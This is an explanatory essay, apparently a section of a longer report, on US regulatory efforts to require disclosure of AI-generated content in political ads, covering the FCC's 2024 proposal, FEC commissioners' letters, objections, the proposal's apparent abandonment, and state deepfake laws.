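The FEC still lacked a quorum on the morning of 7 December 2026. Trump had nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February, and a Senate committee advanced them on a party-line vote on 1 December, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The full Senate planned to vote on the evening of 7 December, and confirmation looked likely. The FEC's backlog had passed 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. If the Senate confirms both nominees, the FEC will have four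 members, so a new rule on AI would need all four votes, including Lindenbaum's and Broussard's.

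## Disclosure in advertising, and what was asked of platforms and election officials

While the FEC was considering Public Citizen's petition, the FCC proposed a different remedy, on-air notices for political ads containing AI-generated content, whether or not the content was deceptive. Jessica Rosenworcel announced the plan on 22 May 2024. In July the commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines to seek public comment on it, according to CommLawCenter's *FCC Attempts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Political Advertising*.

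### How the notices would have worked

The proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024) on 5 August, applied to radio and television stations. It also applied to cable, satellite television and satellite radio companies for programming they controlled, and to American studios that send programmes to foreign stations for broadcast back into the United States.

When a station agreed to sell airtime, it would have to tell the buyer about the disclosure requirement and ask whether the advertisement contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said yes, the station would have to announce, just before or during the advertisement, "This message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." Radio stations would have to read the notice aloud, but television stations could instead display it for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4 per cent of the picture's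 height.

The station would also put the notice in its online political file, a public record of requests to buy political airtime that stations must keep for at least two years. Anyone could then check which advertisements used AI.

The station could rely on the buyer's answer, which kept its costs low but made the system easy to evade. Someone who had faked a rival's confession could deny using AI. An honest buyer might not know whether AI had been used. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that agencies that place advertisements often have no part in making them. The FCC asked for comments on what a station should do if the buyer didn't reply, or if a credible third party contradicted the buyer.

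The definition of AI-generated content was very broad. It covered any image, audio or video "generated using computational technology or other machine-based system" that depicted a person or an event. Read literally, this could include ordinary computer graphics. It would certainly include some harmless uses. For example, the FCC listed as a benefit of AI that a campaign could produce messages in the candidate's own voice in several languages, but those messages would carry the same notice as deceptive ones.

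The proposal and the petition before the FEC would have overlapped only a little:

| | FCC proposal | Public Citizen petition to the FEC |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have new duties | Broadcasters, cable and satellite companies | Federal candidates and their agents |
| Content covered | Any AI-generated content | Deliberately deceptive AI content about an opponent |
| Advertisements covered | Federal and state candidates' advertisements, and issue advertisements | Federal campaigns' communications |
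| Online advertising | Not covered | Covered |

The FCC's plan would have applied to advertisements from independent groups, which § 30124 mostly doesn't cover. But the plan excluded phone calls and everything online, so it would have covered none of the three deceptions that shaped the debate.

Even Joe Morelle, a leading supporter of the plan, cited an online example. In a letter of 16 September, published by the Committee on House Administration Democrats (2024), he described a fake recording of Martin Luther King Jr. endorsing Anthony Hudson, a Republican candidate for Congress in Michigan. The recording appeared on TikTok, according to CyberScoop's *House Dem urges FCC to press ahead with disclosure rule around AI*, so the FCC's rule would not have covered it. Morelle made a better argument from the size of the television market, citing a forecast that political advertising would exceed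 $12 billion in 2024, with broadcast television taking more than 70 per cent.

### The two letters to the FCC

Cooksey (2024) wrote to Rosenworcel on 3 June, before the FCC had published a draft, and argued that Congress had given the FEC sole authority over the Federal Election Campaign Act, including its disclaimer rules. He relied on *Galliano v. United States Postal Service*, a 1988 appeals court decision that barred the Postal Service from imposing its own disclaimers on mail that solicits political contributions. He also objected that a rule would take effect only weeks before the election, which would confuse campaigns and discourage stations from carrying political advertisements. If the FCC went ahead, he wanted it to wait until after 5 November.

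Weintraub (2024) took the opposite view on 6 June, without mentioning Cooksey's letter. She wrote that AI could influence elections in many ways and that "no one agency currently has the jurisdiction or capacity" to address all of them. She wanted the FCC and the FEC to conduct complementary rulemakings, each within its own jurisdiction.

In support of the notices, Weintraub argued that the public would benefit from knowing when political advertisements use AI. She cited a passage from *Citizens United* on how transparency helps voters weigh speakers and messages. She was a critic of that decision and had published an op-ed called "Taking on Citizens United" in 2016, but the Court had upheld disclosure requirements in it. The passage supports her argument only indirectly, because the Court was discussing notices that reveal who is behind a message, while an AI notice reveals how the message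 was made.

The two commissioners also disagreed about the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. Cooksey said that its only provision relating to the FCC dealt with compiling information for the FEC. Weintraub wrote that the act had specifically authorised the FCC to regulate certain disclaimers, and cited 47 U.S.C. § 315(b)(2). That section denies federal candidates the lowest advertising rates if their ads refer to an opponent without identifying the candidate and stating that the candidate approved the ad. Cooksey therefore overstated his point, but the section does not obviously authorise the FCC to require notices about AI. Weintraub did not claim that it did, and deferred to Rosenworcel on the extent of the FCC's powers.

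*Galliano* supports Cooksey's position most strongly on advertisements by federal candidates, and much less on those in state races, which the FEC does not oversee, or on issue advertisements, which the Congressional Research Service noted are generally not regulated by federal campaign finance law. If the FCC could not require AI notices in state-race and issue advertisements, neither agency could.

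Cooksey's warning about conflicting rules also looks weaker in hindsight, because he wrote that the FEC was considering its own regulations but by August was proposing that it make none. On timing, an FCC spokesperson told Communications Daily (2024) that it was unclear why only the FCC's changes would cause chaos, since Cooksey had said the FEC also planned to act in 2024.

Weintraub's letter is evidence that she supported AI notices in principle, but not that she approved of the final wording, which the FCC released seven weeks later. She said she looked forward to reading it.

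### Objections to the notices

Four Republican senators, including the party's Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, wrote to Rosenworcel on the same day Weintraub did. They objected that the FCC had no broad authority over political advertising and that the plan would put unreasonable burdens on local broadcasters and cable companies (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune, McConnell, Schmitt, Cruz Pan FCC Proposal to Regulate Political Speech*, 2024). The free-speech group FIRE also told the FCC that it lacked the power to adopt the rule.

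The FCC argued mainly that it may make rules in the public interest and that stations must take reasonable steps against false or misleading material. It had used the same general power to adopt rules for broadcast contests. It conceded that this power did not extend to cable operators, for which it would need separate authority.

Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman who chairs the Institute for Free Speech, thought the theory had no limit. He told Communications Daily (2024) in October that the FCC might as well let the Federal Reserve regulate political advertisements because campaigns buy them with money. The comparison is unfair, since Congress did give the FCC duties concerning political broadcasting, including the public files. Smith made a more serious complaint that a party frustrated by the FEC's even split tries to move the decision to an agency without real authority over the matter.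 Weintraub's letter, which called for both agencies to act, does not answer that complaint.

Cooksey regarded a mandatory notice as compelled speech. The FCC replied that the notices would not stop anyone from speaking, and that courts treat disclosure as less restrictive than other limits on speech. It tentatively concluded that its rule would survive even strict scrutiny. That seems optimistic, because strict scrutiny requires a narrowly tailored rule and this one did not distinguish between a translated speech and a fabricated one.

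Brendan Carr, the FCC's senior Republican, made the best practical objection. In TV Technology's *FCC’s Carr Opposes Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Content in Political Ads*, he predicted that lawyers would tell clients to put the notice on every political ad as a precaution, in which case viewers would learn almost nothing from it. Carr also complained that the rule would burden broadcasters but not their online competitors.

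The FCC expected the burden on stations to be modest and asked whether to limit the rule to the 60 days before a primary and the 90 days before a general election. A narrower definition would have done more to address Carr's first objection, but someone would then have had to decide which uses of AI were deceptive. Requiring a notice on all AI content was meant to avoid that judgment.

### What became of the proposal

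The FCC made no rule before the 2024 election. On 7 October Carr said he did not expect one in time, and reply comments were not due until 11 October (Neenan, 2024, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*). House Republicans had just introduced the Ending FCC Meddling in Our Elections Act to block the plan.

Carr later became the FCC's chairman, which made adoption unlikely. By December 2026 the FCC had apparently neither adopted the proposal nor announced its withdrawal. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, does not include it among the Media Bureau's proceedings. That is only weak evidence that the FCC abandoned it, because the published list covers only rules likely to have a significant economic effect on many small businesses. The FCC has closed 2,048 inactive proceedings under Carr, according to TV Technology's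 *FCC Closes More Than 2,000 Inactive Proceedings*, but it is unclear whether the proposal was among them.

Carr has not opposed every kind of AI disclosure. In December 2025 he said the FCC would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). That plan concerns AI models, not political advertising.

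In June 2024, Axios (2024) warned that the contest between the FEC and the FCC could end with no federal requirements. That happened, although their rivalry was only part of the reason. The FEC declined to make a rule and later lost its quorum, and the FCC's majority changed after the election.

Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) reported in May that the use of AI advertisements had "exploded" in the midterm campaigns. One supposedly satirical advertisement used fake videos of Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to portray him in a romantic relationship with two Democratic congresswomen. House Democrats planned to push legislation in 2027 if they won control of the chamber.

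In a July 2026 letter, members of Congress asked the FEC, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency to work together against AI risks to the midterms (Office of Representative Lawler, 2026). The request resembles Weintraub's argument that no agency could handle the problem alone.

### Requests to platforms and election officials

Even if the FEC and FCC had both acted as Weintraub wanted, their rules would not have covered a deepfake that an independent group or a private citizen posted online. Miller reported that at Morelle's roundtable on 11 September 2024, the Democratic officials of both agencies wanted federal transparency requirements first, but also urged platforms and social media companies to go further voluntarily.

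Only Rosenworcel's reasoning is on record in any detail. CyberScoop quoted her as hoping that notices on television would be "norm-changing", so that viewers would come to expect them and "might pause" when an online advertisement had none. But people who are used to seeing notices on AI content might also trust a fake more because it has none. Morelle said at the same event that the FEC's and FCC's proposed rules were both well within their jurisdictions. CyberScoop quoted nothing from Weintraub, so it is unclear what she asked of platforms.

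Weintraub had made a clearer demand of social media companies in "Don't abolish political ads on social media. Stop microtargeting.", published in the Washington Post on 1 November 2019. As the title indicates, she opposed a ban on political ads and wanted the companies to change how they distribute them. She returned to microtargeting in an interview and a talk in early 2020, according to the FEC's list of her appearances.

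Unlike an AI notice, a limit on microtargeting affects who sees an advertisement without changing its content. One argument for such a limit is that opponents and reporters have less chance to notice and correct a false claim when only a narrow group sees it. This applies to deepfakes as much as to older kinds of falsehood, but Weintraub is not known to have made the connection. The FCC's proposal counted the ability to tailor messages to particular communities among AI's benefits.

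What Weintraub asked of election officials is even less certain, because the one-sentence report of her keynote includes no specific advice. In the same write-up by the McCourt School of Public Policy, Lia Merivaki, one of the organisers, was summarising the panels, not Weintraub's advice, when she said that fair and secure elections require cooperation among officials, civil society, technology providers and news organisations.

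### State laws and rules that ignore the technology

States moved faster than the federal agencies. By the FCC's count, eleven states, including California, Texas, Idaho and Utah, had laws on AI deepfakes in political communications in mid-2024. Another 28 had bills pending. By 2026, 31 states had such laws. These laws did not require a fourth vote at the FEC or depend on how the FCC interpreted its powers.

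The FCC found that state measures varied widely and that some exempted advertisements aired by broadcast stations, so the number of measures is a poor guide to protection. The FCC's proposed rule would have set the same requirements for stations in every state. Without it, whether an advertisement needs a notice may depend on the state.

Most of these measures single out AI, and the case against doing so is fairly strong. A doctored photograph or an actor's imitation can mislead voters just as badly, while much AI content misleads no one. A law against deception itself would cover deceptive photographs and imitations without restricting AI content that deceives no one. Section 30124 already targets deception regardless of the technology used, but it binds too few people, and even under a broader ban someone would still have to prove the deception in each case.

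Kramer's fine came eight months after the New Hampshire primary, but a disclosure notice would reach viewers with the advertisement, provided the buyer had told the station the truth.
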